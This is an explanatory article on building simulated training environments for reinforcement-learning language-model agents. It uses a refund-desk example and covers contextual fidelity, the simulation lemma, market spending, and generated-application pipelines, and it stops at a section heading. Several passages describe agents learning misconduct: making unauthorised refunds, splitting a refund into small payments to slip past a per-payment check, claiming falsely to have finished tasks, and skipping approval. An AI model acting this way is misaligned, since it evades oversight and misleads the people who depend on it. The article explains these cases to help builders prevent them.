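# Realistic context in simulated training environments for reinforcement learning agents

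## What a training world is and why it is simulated

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome and adjusts its behaviour to favour actions that scored well. Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use this method to teach the models office work such as changing a passenger's booking, reconciling accounts or fixing a bug in a code repository. Most of this practice happens in simulations. Engineers build a working copy of an airline's booking system or a company's shared files, connect the model to it and let the model attempt the same task many times.

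Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, trace the current wave of training environments to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Such problems need little surrounding detail, since an equation has the same solution whoever asks, but in office work, whether a refund is right depends on the customer's ticket, the company's rules and perhaps what a colleague promised last week. The interviewees see office tasks like this as a major area of growth, so builders now have to decide how much of that surrounding detail to simulate.

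### Fixed examples and systems that respond

Developers can give a model synthetic material in two forms. Suppose the task is to move a passenger from a Tuesday flight to a Wednesday one for at most 80 euros extra.

As synthetic data, the task is a complete transcript written by a language model, containing the passenger's request, a search, a list of flights, the change of booking and a confirmation. The developer collects thousands of these transcripts and trains another model to reproduce the agent's side of them, a procedure called supervised fine-tuning. The flights exist only in the text, so the transcript doesn't show what would have happened if the model in training had picked a different one.

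In a synthetic environment, the same task is a running program with a database of passengers, tickets, seats and fares, a set of functions the agent may call, and code that changes the database when the agent calls them. The order of the steps now matters. An agent that cancels the Tuesday ticket before checking whether Wednesday has a free seat may leave the database with no flight booked for the passenger.

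*Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research project by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues that builds simulated applications, argues that imitation limits how much an agent can learn, because an agent that sees only flawless examples gets no practice in correcting its own errors or in judging when the task is finished. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), adds that a fixed dataset stays equally hard while the model using it improves, so the examples are too hard at first or too easy later.

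Barber and Denain's interviewees found fine-tuning on fixed examples more practical where good examples are easy to produce but a reliable automatic check is not. One founder said that laboratories that are behind rely on it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Developers also save an agent's successful attempts in an environment and reuse them as fixed examples.

### The learning loop

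The *state* is everything true in the simulated system at a given moment, including every ticket, every free seat and the balance on the passenger's card. Pandya and colleagues identify the state with the application's database and treat the screen as only a view of it. The agent never sees the whole state. It receives an *observation*, such as a list of five Wednesday flights, and chooses an *action*, such as a request to hold seat 14C. The environment's code then computes the next state and returns a new observation. This repeats until the agent stops or runs out of turns, and one complete attempt is a *rollout*. At the end, a *verifier*, the program or model that determines whether the attempt succeeded, sets the *reward*, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

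The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Li and colleagues write it as π(a | h), the probability of taking action a given the history h of everything the agent has seen and done. For a language model, the policy consists of the model's parameters, and the actions are mostly text. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor slightly below one. When the only reward is a 1 or 0 at the end and nothing is discounted, the expected total reward equals the success rate.

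A common way of adjusting the policy compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Let the agent try the rebooking eight times, and let two attempts succeed. The eight rewards add up to 2, so their mean is 0.25. Each attempt's *advantage* is its own reward minus that mean:

- each of the two successes: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each of the six failures: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The update then raises the probability of the actions in the two successful rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the six failures, in proportion to these numbers. Nobody has to label the good steps, because over many tasks the steps that appear more often in successes become more likely.

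Pandya and colleagues use this plain form. The better-known version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Li and colleagues describe, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is about 0.43, so the two values become roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Dividing gives a rare success more weight. With one success in eight, the advantage of that success is 0.875 in the plain form and about 2.65 after dividing.

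If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. Builders therefore care about difficulty. Pandya and colleagues ran their starting model four times on each task and kept only the tasks it solved once, twice or three times. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Group size matters at such low rates because, at 2.5 per cent, about 82 per cent of groups of eight contain no success, against about 20 per cent of groups of 64.

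The simulated surroundings affect the update only through what the agent observes and what the verifier rewards. Suppose the passenger holds a cheap ticket that the real airline does not let anyone change, but the simulation has no such rule. The two attempts that changed the ticket earn +0.75. An attempt in which the agent asked about the fare conditions, and ran out of turns waiting for an answer that nobody had written, earns −0.25. Training has then made the model a little less likely to check, even though every part of the training system worked correctly. This differs from reward hacking, in which the agent earns reward in a way the designer did not intend, without doing the task, because here the agent did the task that the designer set.

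### Why agents seldom practise on live systems

Training on the airline's own website would get its rules right, but it would also change real bookings, with no way to restore them between attempts. A modest run of a thousand tasks with eight attempts each would make up to 8,000 such changes in a single pass, and later attempts would find seats already taken by earlier ones. This would break the group comparison, which assumes that all eight attempts at a task start from the same state.

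Pandya and colleagues list further obstacles. Websites throttle automated traffic far below the rate that training requires. The systems worth learning, such as email, banking and health records, require a login, and every action in them affects somebody's real account. Pages change, listings expire and dates roll forward, so a task changes between its first attempt and its thousandth. Li and colleagues also cite cost and data privacy. Some companies object to agents using their sites. Barber and Denain note that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and has sued the AI search company Perplexity over a shopping agent.

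Grading is the least visible difficulty. An outsider cannot read an airline's database, so on a live site a second model usually has to judge from screenshots whether the booking went through. Pandya and colleagues report that this judge typically errs by accepting an agent's confident but false claim to have finished the task. An occasional wrong verdict barely changes a benchmark's average score, but in training it would reward the false claim and lead the agent to make more of them. In a simulation, the builder owns the database and can check for the booking by comparing the contents before and after the task.

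Pandya and colleagues freeze the calendar and the data in their applications, giving up some surface realism for control. Not all developers rely only on simulations. Fara, an earlier line of Microsoft agents, learned from a mixture of live and synthetic websites. Plato, a San Francisco start-up that sells simulated jobs, also plans to send agents out on real tasks to gather experience, according to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026).

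### Contextual fidelity

Practitioners do not agree on names for the parts of a training world. Barber and Denain found that some use "environment" for a single software container with one task, while others use it for a whole collection. The terms below closely follow those of Pandya and colleagues, whose usage is the clearest.

An *environment* is the simulated system an agent acts on. It consists of a state, the actions the agent can take, and the rules for how those actions change the state. A *training world* is an environment together with its tasks and the verifier that grades them. In the rebooking case, the fare rule could be missing from any of these parts, since the booking code might not enforce it, the tasks might never involve a restricted ticket, or the verifier might not check for violations.

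*Contextual fidelity* is how closely a training world reproduces the records, rules, people, history and consequences that affect which action is right in the real setting. A *thin world* is a training world that lacks these features, however convincing it looks. A detail counts towards contextual fidelity if it could change the right action. The airline's logo could not, but its fare conditions could, and so could a note on the passenger's file saying that an agent had already promised her a free change.

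Contextual fidelity is therefore different from both visual realism and accurate physics, the traditional concern of simulators for robots and vehicles. A copy of an airline's website may match the original down to the typeface but let anyone change any ticket, while a plain text interface may enforce every fare rule, keep a record of last week's complaint and charge the card. Similarly, a driving simulator can compute tyre friction to several decimal places but leave out situations such as giving way to an ambulance.

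"Contextual fidelity" is not an established technical term, and the closest published terms each cover part of its meaning. Pandya and colleagues use *behavioural fidelity* to mean that controls, permissions and errors follow the real product's logic, and *depth* to mean that an agent can carry out every workflow its tasks demand and leave a checkable effect. Depth is measured against the builder's own list of workflows, so a world could meet that standard and still lack detail if, for example, nobody thought to list a restricted ticket. Lin and Wang, whom Pandya and colleagues cite for practical experience with large training systems, list *realism* first among five requirements. Li and colleagues name correctness, *fidelity*, diversity and complexity as four qualities of an environment, and conclude that researchers have done far less work on evaluating the other three than on correctness.

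Companies that sell environments use the word more freely. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simulated customer-support organisation from one such company, Surge AI, has "high-fidelity" in its subtitle. It supports the label partly with a count of more than 2,500 entities of 14 types. That count measures the size of the simulated company but doesn't show how many of those entities would change what a support agent ought to do.

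### Cirrus Sleep and the market for training worlds

The most elaborate training worlds now simulate whole companies. Cirrus Sleep, Inc., built by the AI data company Turing, is a fictional business that sells sleep products direct to consumers. Weichsel (2026), who leads the project at Turing, reports in *Introducing CEO Bench* that it has more than 1,100 files covering one financial year, including contracts, payroll, board papers, customer support records and internal messages, and that practitioners have written more than 500 tasks based on them. The payroll matches the staff list and the accounts match the bank statements, but some other figures are inconsistent by design. For example, the number of orders in the books differs from the number on the sales platform, as happens in real firms, and the agent has to know which one a given question calls for.

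This is contextual fidelity in the sense defined above, because the right answer to a sum depends on which record the company treats as authoritative. Turing's own test suggests that these tasks are hard for current models. Six models attempted 40 of the tasks once each, and the best averaged 41.3 out of 100. Weichsel reports that the instructive errors were not in arithmetic. For example, one model was asked to reconcile an adjustment that the company recorded only by month, and it invented a breakdown by individual order. Turing was testing its own product, and with one run per task the ranking of the models deserves little weight.

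Turing presents this first release as a tool for evaluation, though it says its simulated companies in general are built for both evaluation and training. In a report from about December 2026, summarised by the radio station WOWO, The Atlantic named Cirrus Sleep among the fictional businesses that AI companies use for training. The invented employees have salaries and personal lives, suffer burnout and rarely take time off, and the report raised the concern that agents might absorb these norms along with the work. It also described a simulated wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living home, with more than 100 fictional documents, including a death certificate. Companies hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to write such scenarios, according to the report.

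Total spending on training environments is uncertain because the largest figures are for intended spending. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Fortune (2026) wrote in March that major laboratories were reportedly considering sums above $1 billion. Stanciuc reports that the training firm micro1 said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data for practice environments, and that Plato has raised $19 million in total. Scale AI, another vendor, claims that nearly half of its new data training projects involve reinforcement learning environments. The research firm Sacra estimates that Fleet, which builds replicas of business software, reached annualised revenue of $60 million in April 2026, up from $1 million in 2025. The $60 million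 is one quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

Barber and Denain heard of environment contracts worth six or seven figures a quarter, and of typical tasks priced at $200 to $2,000. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack at around $300,000. Developers still spend far less on environments than on computing power, on which OpenAI alone was projected to spend about $19 billion for research and development in 2026. The start-up Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, more than most tasks cost to write, so a developer who saves money on a poor task can waste more running it. Poor tasks are common. A researcher at one laboratory, who saw good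 reasons for copying websites, told Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that builders let a language model write the copy and barely check the result.

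## Deciding which details the world must contain

A simulated environment can't reproduce a whole company, so its builder has to choose which details to include. The refund desk of an online shop is an example small enough to work through in full.

### A refund desk without its rule

Staff at this shop may refund orders of up to 100 euros, but a supervisor must first approve refunds for larger orders. The payment system pays whatever amount staff enter, even if it's above the limit and nobody has approved it, and the finance department looks for violations afterwards. One refund ticket in ten is for an order above the limit.

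A builder now makes a training world for an agent that will do this job. The world has a queue of tickets and three functions for refunding an order in full, sending a message and closing a ticket. The tickets describe what went wrong with the order but not its price. The limit appears nowhere, and there is no supervisor. The verifier gives a reward of 1 if the agent has refunded the customer and closed the ticket, and 0 otherwise.

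Suppose an agent makes eight early attempts at a ticket that in the real shop would concern a 300-euro order. In five, it refunds the order and closes the ticket, earning a reward of 1. In the other three, it asks for permission to refund, gets no answer and runs out of turns, earning 0. The mean reward is 0.625, so each hasty attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and each cautious one −0.625. Over many tickets, such updates train the agent to always refund at once. Its training score is then 100 per cent, so every advantage is zero and further training changes nothing.

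In the shop, this agent closes all 1,000 tickets but makes an unauthorised payment on 100 of them. If the shop counts those 100 as failures, the agent's real score is 90 per cent. If the shop judges that one unauthorised payment does as much harm as ten properly closed tickets do good, the total is 900 − 1,000 = −100, and the shop would have done better without the agent.

### Changing one fact at a time

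Contextual fidelity covers the details that could change which action is best. A builder should also include details that change how good that action is. The price of the order matters, for example, because the agent should pay 80 euros without asking but ask before paying 300. A builder can apply this test without mathematics by showing real tickets to an experienced member of staff, changing one fact at a time, and asking what they would do after each change.

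A detail that changes how good an action is can affect earlier decisions, even if it doesn't change which action is best. For example, an agent should ask its supervisor about a 300-euro refund whether the answer will take five minutes or two days. But if it will take two days, the agent should also have warned the customer in its first reply. An agent trained only with a supervisor who answers instantly would never learn to give that warning.

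Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a closely related idea mathematically. They studied agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and they wanted to know what such a model has to get right. A model here consists of rewards r and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state, the model produces an update:

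T_π v(s) = the expected value of r(s, A) + γ v(S′)

Here A is the action that the policy picks in state s, S′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The update adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of S′. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and set of functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models qualify. If the sets include every possible policy and function, only the true model does. A builder who wants a world for any task and any agent therefore needs an exact copy, while one who has settled on the tasks can leave out a great deal. Grimm and colleagues also prove that, when the model can't represent everything, the model that best predicts the next state may not be value equivalent, even if a value-equivalent model was available. Similarly,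 a builder with a fixed budget can leave out details the tasks require by spending it on whatever is easiest to compare with the original.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background of the real environment. A simulator without the television scores poorly on any measure that compares full recordings, because the static is unpredictable and makes up much of what there is to predict. Yet every policy earns the same reward in both, so the simulator doesn't need the television for training.

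At the refund desk, this equivalence depends on which policies the builder considers. Suppose the builder checks the simulation by replaying tickets that human staff closed without help. Staff follow the rule, so all these tickets are below 100 euros, and the simulation matches the shop on every one. The two differ only under a policy that pays large refunds without asking, which is the policy that training produces. The check therefore has to include policies that break the rule.

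The comparison must also use the shop's own definition of success. If the shop cared only about paying customers and closing tickets, the thin desk would be a faithful copy of it.

### Situations that look the same to the agent

Changing the verifier to penalise unauthorised payments won't fix this on its own, because the tickets still don't show the price. If an 80-euro ticket and a 300-euro ticket give the agent the same history, its policy must be the same for both.

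Suppose the new verifier uses these rewards, with a small deduction for taking up a supervisor's time:

| Order | Pay at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 euros | 1 | 0.8 |
| Above 100 euros | −5 | 0.8 |

An agent that can't see prices earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 per ticket if it always pays at once and 0.8 if it always asks, so it learns to ask about every refund, even for a 12-euro phone case. If the penalty is only −0.5, always paying at once earns 0.85, so the agent learns to do that instead. The two policies earn the same at a penalty of −1, and choosing between them at random never beats the better one. An agent that can see prices pays small refunds at once, asks about large ones, and earns 0.98 whether the penalty is −5 or −0.5.

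If the shop keeps the price on a separate order page instead of on the ticket, the simulation should do the same, because opening that page is part of the job. If a builder prints the price on every ticket for convenience, the agent never needs to look it up during training.

### How small errors accumulate

Even a careful simulation gets some things wrong. A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, bounds how much these errors can distort the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), for an algorithm that builds a partial model of an unknown environment as it explores. They assumed that the model and the real environment share the same states, and that every reward and transition probability in the model is accurate to within a small number α. If α is small enough, the model predicts the return of any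 policy over T steps to within a chosen error. The required α shrinks with the square of both the number of states and the number of steps.

Later researchers restated the lemma in the form most people now use. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set it out as follows. The real and the simulated environment have the same states, actions and discount factor γ, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe the errors:

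- ε_R is the largest difference between the real and simulated reward in any state (the sup norm).
- ε_T is the largest difference in transitions from any state. To measure it, take the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state and add up the absolute differences (the L1 norm).

For every policy and every starting state, the simulated value then differs from the real value by at most

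ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps before discounting makes later rewards negligible. The reward term grows in proportion to the horizon. The transition term grows with its square, because each step is another chance for the simulation to put the agent in the wrong state, and one wrong state can affect every step after it.

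Consider a simulator that goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps. That 1 per cent of probability is missing from the correct next state and added to a wrong one, so ε_T is 0.02. Assume the rewards are exact. Lobel and Parr also derive a tighter bound, the smallest that holds in every case, and the two compare like this:

| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Standard bound on the error | Tighter bound |
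|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 24.5 | 16.4 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

At 100 steps, the standard bound is nearly as large as the highest possible value, so it is almost uninformative. It is too loose because it counts new errors in rollouts that have already gone wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after each step. In this example, the overlap after t steps is at least 0.99^t.

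If a simulation has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, about 90 per cent of rollouts are still free of error after 10 steps, 60 per cent after 50 and 37 per cent after 100. Office tasks usually give a single reward at the end, so on a 50-step task a fixed policy's success rate can differ by up to about 40 percentage points between simulation and reality. A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in simulation could succeed only about 50 per cent of the time in reality. This is the worst case, since many errors do not affect the outcome.

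*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward errors are less serious than transition errors. This is true for small errors, but a missing rule is rarely a small error. At the refund desk, the simulation gives a reward of 1 for an unauthorised payment that the shop would score as 0. Since ε_R is the largest reward error in any state, it equals 1. The bound then rises to its highest possible value, so the lemma guarantees nothing, even though nine tickets in ten are perfectly accurate.

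### Why training makes it worse

The lemma holds for every policy, including the trained one, as long as ε_R and ε_T are the largest errors anywhere. Builders rarely know these maximums, but they can measure an average error by running ordinary rollouts and counting how often the simulation departs from the real system. That average then changes during training because the agent visits different states.

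Suppose the builder has repaired the refund desk by adding a supervisor and a check for unapproved refunds above 100 euros. The check looks at each payment separately, so an agent can refund a 300-euro order in three payments of 100 euros without being caught, although the real finance department would count this as a violation. The untrained agent splits a refund once in 200 attempts. Splitting always succeeds, while an honest request is sometimes refused or runs out of turns. Splitting therefore earns a higher average reward, and training makes it more common. By the end of training, the agent could be splitting nearly all large refunds.

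Errors that hurt the agent appear less often as training continues, because the agent learns to avoid them. If the simulated supervisor often fails to reply, for example, the agent learns to stop asking, and the fault gradually disappears from the logs. The builder sees a rising score whether the errors help the agent or hurt it.

Dann and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between average accuracy and what an optimiser can exploit. A model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They express the risk with a coverage constant, κ. If the trained agent spends 30 per cent of its steps in situations that made up 1 per cent of the builder's sample, κ is at least 30, and an average error of 1 per cent in the sample could become 30 per cent in training. If the sample contains none of those situations, there is no guarantee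 about the error in training. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning gives a similar version of the lemma, in which the error grows as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data.

Lobel and Parr show that the policy with the highest simulated score can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the error bound for a fixed policy. This is because the simulated score may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

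Similar top scores in the simulation and the real setting are therefore weak evidence that the simulation is faithful. Dann and colleagues rank four standards of fidelity, from matching complete recordings of what happens down to matching only the best achievable score, and they reject the last as too weak for training. At the refund desk, for example, the best possible score is 100 per cent in the thin world and close to 100 per cent in the shop, where an agent achieves it by asking when it should. The two policies that achieve these scores behave differently on every large refund.

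The paper proposes finding the policy on which simulation and reality disagree most, and correcting the simulator there. It proves that an agent rewarded for finding errors can do this search. In experiments on continuous control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Those tasks are far simpler than office software, and the method needs access to the real environment to identify errors. For a refund desk, that would mean a test account on the shop's own system or a good archive of past cases. But a builder can apply part of the idea with less effort by reading the highest-scoring rollouts first and asking whether the shop would have accepted them.

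### Two published checklists

Pandya and colleagues answer the question of what to include with their definition of depth, under which every workflow in the tasks must work from start to finish through the interface and leave a checkable effect. A simulated bank without a mortgage department can be deep if no task involves a mortgage. A booking site on which the agent can't set the number of guests is shallow however many pages it has. They break the definition down into five properties, which look like this at the refund desk:

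| Property | What it requires | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural fidelity | Controls, permissions and errors follow the real product's logic | The refund function pays any amount, as the shop's does |
| Coherent state | One person's action shows up for everyone it concerns | A request reaches the supervisor, and the reply reaches the agent |
| Workflow depth | An early choice limits what can happen later | After a refusal, the agent must explain the decision to the customer |
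| Authoritative verification | Success depends on the application's records, not on the screen | The grader reads the payments and approvals |
| Domain value | The workflow is worth improving | Refunds are frequent and mistakes are expensive |

The entry for behavioural fidelity has the simulation allow large refunds, even though blocking them might seem safer. A simulation that is stricter than the real system can mislead an agent as badly as one that is too lax. An agent trained with a block can learn to try every payment and ask only when the system refuses. The shop's system never refuses, so in use that agent would make the same 100 unauthorised payments as before.

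The other four properties describe how the world works, while domain value helps the builder decide where the expense is justified. Pandya and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty of important systems to permissions, shared state and audit histories, which cheap copies tend to skip. In their own small comparison, a model trained in a shallow world did no better than an untrained one.

Lin and Wang, who train web agents at Amazon's AGI Lab, give a different list of five in Amazon Science's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* (2026): realism, explorability, data diversity and "hydration", correct verifiers, and stable infrastructure. Pandya and colleagues say that three of the five correspond to properties of their own, without saying which. Correct verifiers clearly match authoritative verification, and realism and explorability seem to fall under behavioural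 fidelity.

Lin and Wang use *realism* to mean that a page's structure, layout and scripts should be close to those of the open web. Layout matters for their agents, which click on pages, because the position of a button determines which click is right. The claim that appearance is unimportant still holds for the refund agent, which calls functions.

*Explorability* means that the environment must still respond when the agent takes a wrong turn. If most buttons are fake, the agent learns a single successful path and fails when anything unexpected happens. *Hydration* means filling the world with many varied records. It affects context directly, because an agent working at a refund desk learns nothing about the 100-euro rule, even if the rule is programmed correctly, when every order in the database costs 40 euros. Similarly, Lin and Wang prefer the task "Buy the cheapest blue cotton shirt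 available in size M" to "Buy a shirt", since the longer version forces the agent to search, filter and compare prices.

Pandya and colleagues treat stable infrastructure as an engineering matter and leave it off their list, but the refund desk example suggests a reason to include it. If the program that plays the supervisor crashes in one conversation out of five and the system records those attempts as failures, an agent that asks for approval loses a fifth of the successes it would otherwise have on large refunds. The crashes therefore give the agent false information about supervisors.

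Lin and Wang's list has no equivalent of coherent state or workflow depth. A refund desk with no supervisor could meet all five of its requirements, as long as no task mentioned a supervisor. Echoverse's definition has the same gap that the restricted airline ticket showed. Someone has to put "get approval for a refund above the limit" on the list of workflows, and the only way to learn that this workflow exists is to ask the people who do the job.

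### The refund desk repaired

Five additions are needed, and leaving out any one of them lets the agent learn something wrong.

- **Order values.** They belong where the shop keeps them, and they must fall on both sides of the limit, with some close to it. The builder may raise the share of large orders from 10 to 30 per cent to give the agent more practice. Once the agent can see the price, the share no longer affects what it should do on a given ticket.
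- **The rule.** It should be in a staff handbook or in the agent's instructions. If only the verifier contains it, the agent may discover the figure of 100 euros by trial and error and keep using it after the shop raises the limit to 150. Changing the limit from task to task, a form of randomisation, makes reading the handbook worthwhile.
- **An approver.** The supervisor has to answer, sometimes after a delay, and sometimes has to refuse. With a supervisor who always agrees, an agent that sends the request and pays without reading the reply scores as well as one that waits.
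- **An audit record.** It stores who approved which amount for which order, and when. Without the time, nobody can distinguish permission from an approval that arrived after the payment.
- **A grader that reads the record.** It should add up all payments for an order, so that splitting doesn't help, and require an earlier approval for any total above the limit. After a refusal, success means closing the ticket with an explanation and no payment.

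Echoverse's standard grader checks the database for a reference change and allows any others, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read still passes. If the reference included only "refund paid, ticket closed", the unauthorised payment would also pass. For large orders, the reference therefore has to include the approval.

If the supervisor approves all three requests in the same eight attempts at the 300-euro ticket, and the agent then pays, the three cautious attempts earn 1 and the five hasty ones earn 0. The mean is 0.375, so the cautious attempts have an advantage of +0.625 and the hasty ones −0.375. In the thin world these advantages had the opposite signs, although the agent behaved the same way at the start of training.

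The builder may leave out the shop's logo, its marketing department, the supervisor's private life and the layout of the warehouse. Other details depend on the shop's rules. Parcel tracking is needed only if the shop refunds lost parcels differently from damaged ones, and a customer's earlier refunds are needed only if the shop limits how many refunds each person can get.

The theory allows too much clutter to be left out, however. In the television example, the static can go because it changes no policy's reward, but this assumes that the policy ignores it. A language model processes all the text in its input, and one trained only on tidy two-line tickets may mishandle a real one with a forwarded email chain, three signatures and an angry postscript about the courier. None of that changes the right action, so the builder doesn't have to copy this shop's clutter exactly, but the agent still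 needs practice at finding the price and the rule among irrelevant text.

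## Building the application and filling it with data

Suppose the agent at the refund desk asks for approval of a 300-euro refund, answers two other tickets and then looks up its request. The environment has to return the same request, for the same amount, with the supervisor's reply attached. Builders have three main ways to make such an environment:

| Approach | Where it keeps the state | Main cost | Typical failure |
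|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a database | Rows in tables | Writing and debugging the program | Bugs, and rules that nobody programmed |
| A language model that invents each response | The text passed to the model | A model call at every step | A plausible reply that contradicts the facts |
| An environment derived from real tool descriptions | A program, a model or the live service | Varies with what runs behind the tools | Correct function names without the company's own rules |

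### A thousand generated applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, automated the first approach. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, used GPT-5 to write 1,000 small applications with ten tasks each. It works in this order:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model invents further applications, such as a veterinary practice suite or a warehouse inventory system. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites that only display content, and caps stop online shops from dominating.
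2. For each application, the model writes ten tasks that an agent can complete through function calls, starting from a logged-in account.
3. The model designs a database, adding a table only if one of the tasks needs it.
4. It fills the tables with records that make every task possible. A task about updating a product's stock, for example, needs a product with some stock.
5. It writes a specification of the functions and then the program itself. In pilot tests, writing the program directly often produced inconsistent interfaces when there were more than 30 functions.
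6. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before and after the attempt. During training, GPT-5 reads the output of this check alongside the rollout and decides the reward.

The pipeline runs each piece of code as soon as the model writes it. If the code crashes, the pipeline sends a summary of the error back to the model, which gets up to five tries. To save money, the pipeline accepts a database in which up to a tenth of the tables or inserted records fail. The average application has about 18 tables, 35 functions and 2,000 lines of code. Generation cost about $57 per 100 samples. If one sample means one application, each application cost about 57 cents, compared with the $20,000 that SemiAnalysis reports for a replica of a website.

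This inexpensive method limits contextual fidelity because the tables exist only to serve the tasks. A refund desk whose ten tasks never mention approval, for example, would have nowhere to record an approval. Wang and colleagues also left out logins and access control, and they warn that an over-eager agent could therefore read data or make irreversible changes without authorisation.

Retrying after a crash doesn't catch programs that run but do the wrong thing. When two models reviewed 100 of the applications, GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 per cent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 83 per cent. Most bugs affected only a few functions or unusual inputs, but GPT-5.1 judged 14.0 per cent of tasks impossible to complete, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 11.5 per cent impossible. During training, about 4 per cent of rollouts ran into an environment error.

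### What agents learned in them

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 526 of the applications, the most their computing budget allowed. They compared the results with two alternatives. In one, GPT-5 simulated the environment, using the same tasks and functions but no program or database. The other was EnvScaler, a separate project that generated 191 applications in code from existing sets of tasks.

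The three benchmarks differ from the training material. BFCLv3 mostly tests whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments, τ²-bench simulates customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and MCP-Universe connects the agent to real services such as maps and financial data. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | Before training | GPT-5 as environment | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
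|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 billion | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| | 8 billion | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| | 14 billion | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 billion | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| | 8 billion | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| | 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 billion | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| | 8 billion | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| | 14 billion | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

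The programs did better than GPT-5's simulation in all nine comparisons. Because the tasks and functions were the same, this is good evidence for keeping state in a database. But some of the margins are tiny. The percentages for MCP-Universe imply a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest model went from 11 successes to 12.

On BFCLv3, most of the overall improvement came from single-turn questions, and the training's penalty for badly formed function calls may explain part of it. A database should help most over many turns, because its main advantage is that facts stay the same from one turn to the next. Yet on the multi-turn part, the smallest model fell from 39.4 to 38.0 and the middle one rose only from 43.9 to 45.0. The largest gained almost five points, but it gained slightly more with GPT-5 as the environment. On τ²-bench, where conversations run over many turns, the gains were between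 2 and 7 points.

EnvScaler did better than Agent World Model on τ²-bench at both sizes tested. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks EnvScaler started from may overlap with the benchmark.

The 8-billion-parameter model also got worse at recognising when no available function fits the request, with its score falling from 76.4 to 70.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their format reward, which favours calling a function over declining. Declining was never the right answer in their tasks, so the agent had no chance to learn it.

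### Checking behaviour before using the application

Echoverse has twelve training worlds instead of a thousand, and Pandya and colleagues put more work into each one. An application can run without crashing even if it pays refunds without approval, so the builder has to state what it should do and test that it does.

Their factory starts from a few hand-written scenarios, tasks and features. Software agents expand these into a specification and then into *machine-checkable claims*, statements about the application that a program can test. For a calendar, one claim might be that cancelling a meeting removes it from both participants' calendars. The agents generate the database, server code and web pages only after writing the claims.

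The agents have four roles:

- *Builders* write the application.
- *Verifiers* test each claim by using the pages as a person would and reading the database behind them.
- *Triagers* group failures that seem to share a cause and decide which layer needs changing.
- *Fixers* make the repair, test it again and undo it if it breaks something else.

No agent is the only judge of its own work, and people supervise the whole process. Grouping the failures saves effort because a single broken control can block many tasks.

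An application must pass at least 95 per cent of its claims before it can advance. The factory records each remaining failure as either a *hard blocker* or an *advisory risk*, because a misaligned label is harmless but a missing permission check could teach the agent to ignore permissions. An application with an open blocker can't advance even if it passes 99 per cent of its claims. The tasks then have to reach a separate 95 per cent threshold.

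This procedure finds faults that Agent World Model's pipeline would miss, but it takes more work per application. It also covers only what somebody thought to list, as does Echoverse's definition of depth.

### Language models as simulators

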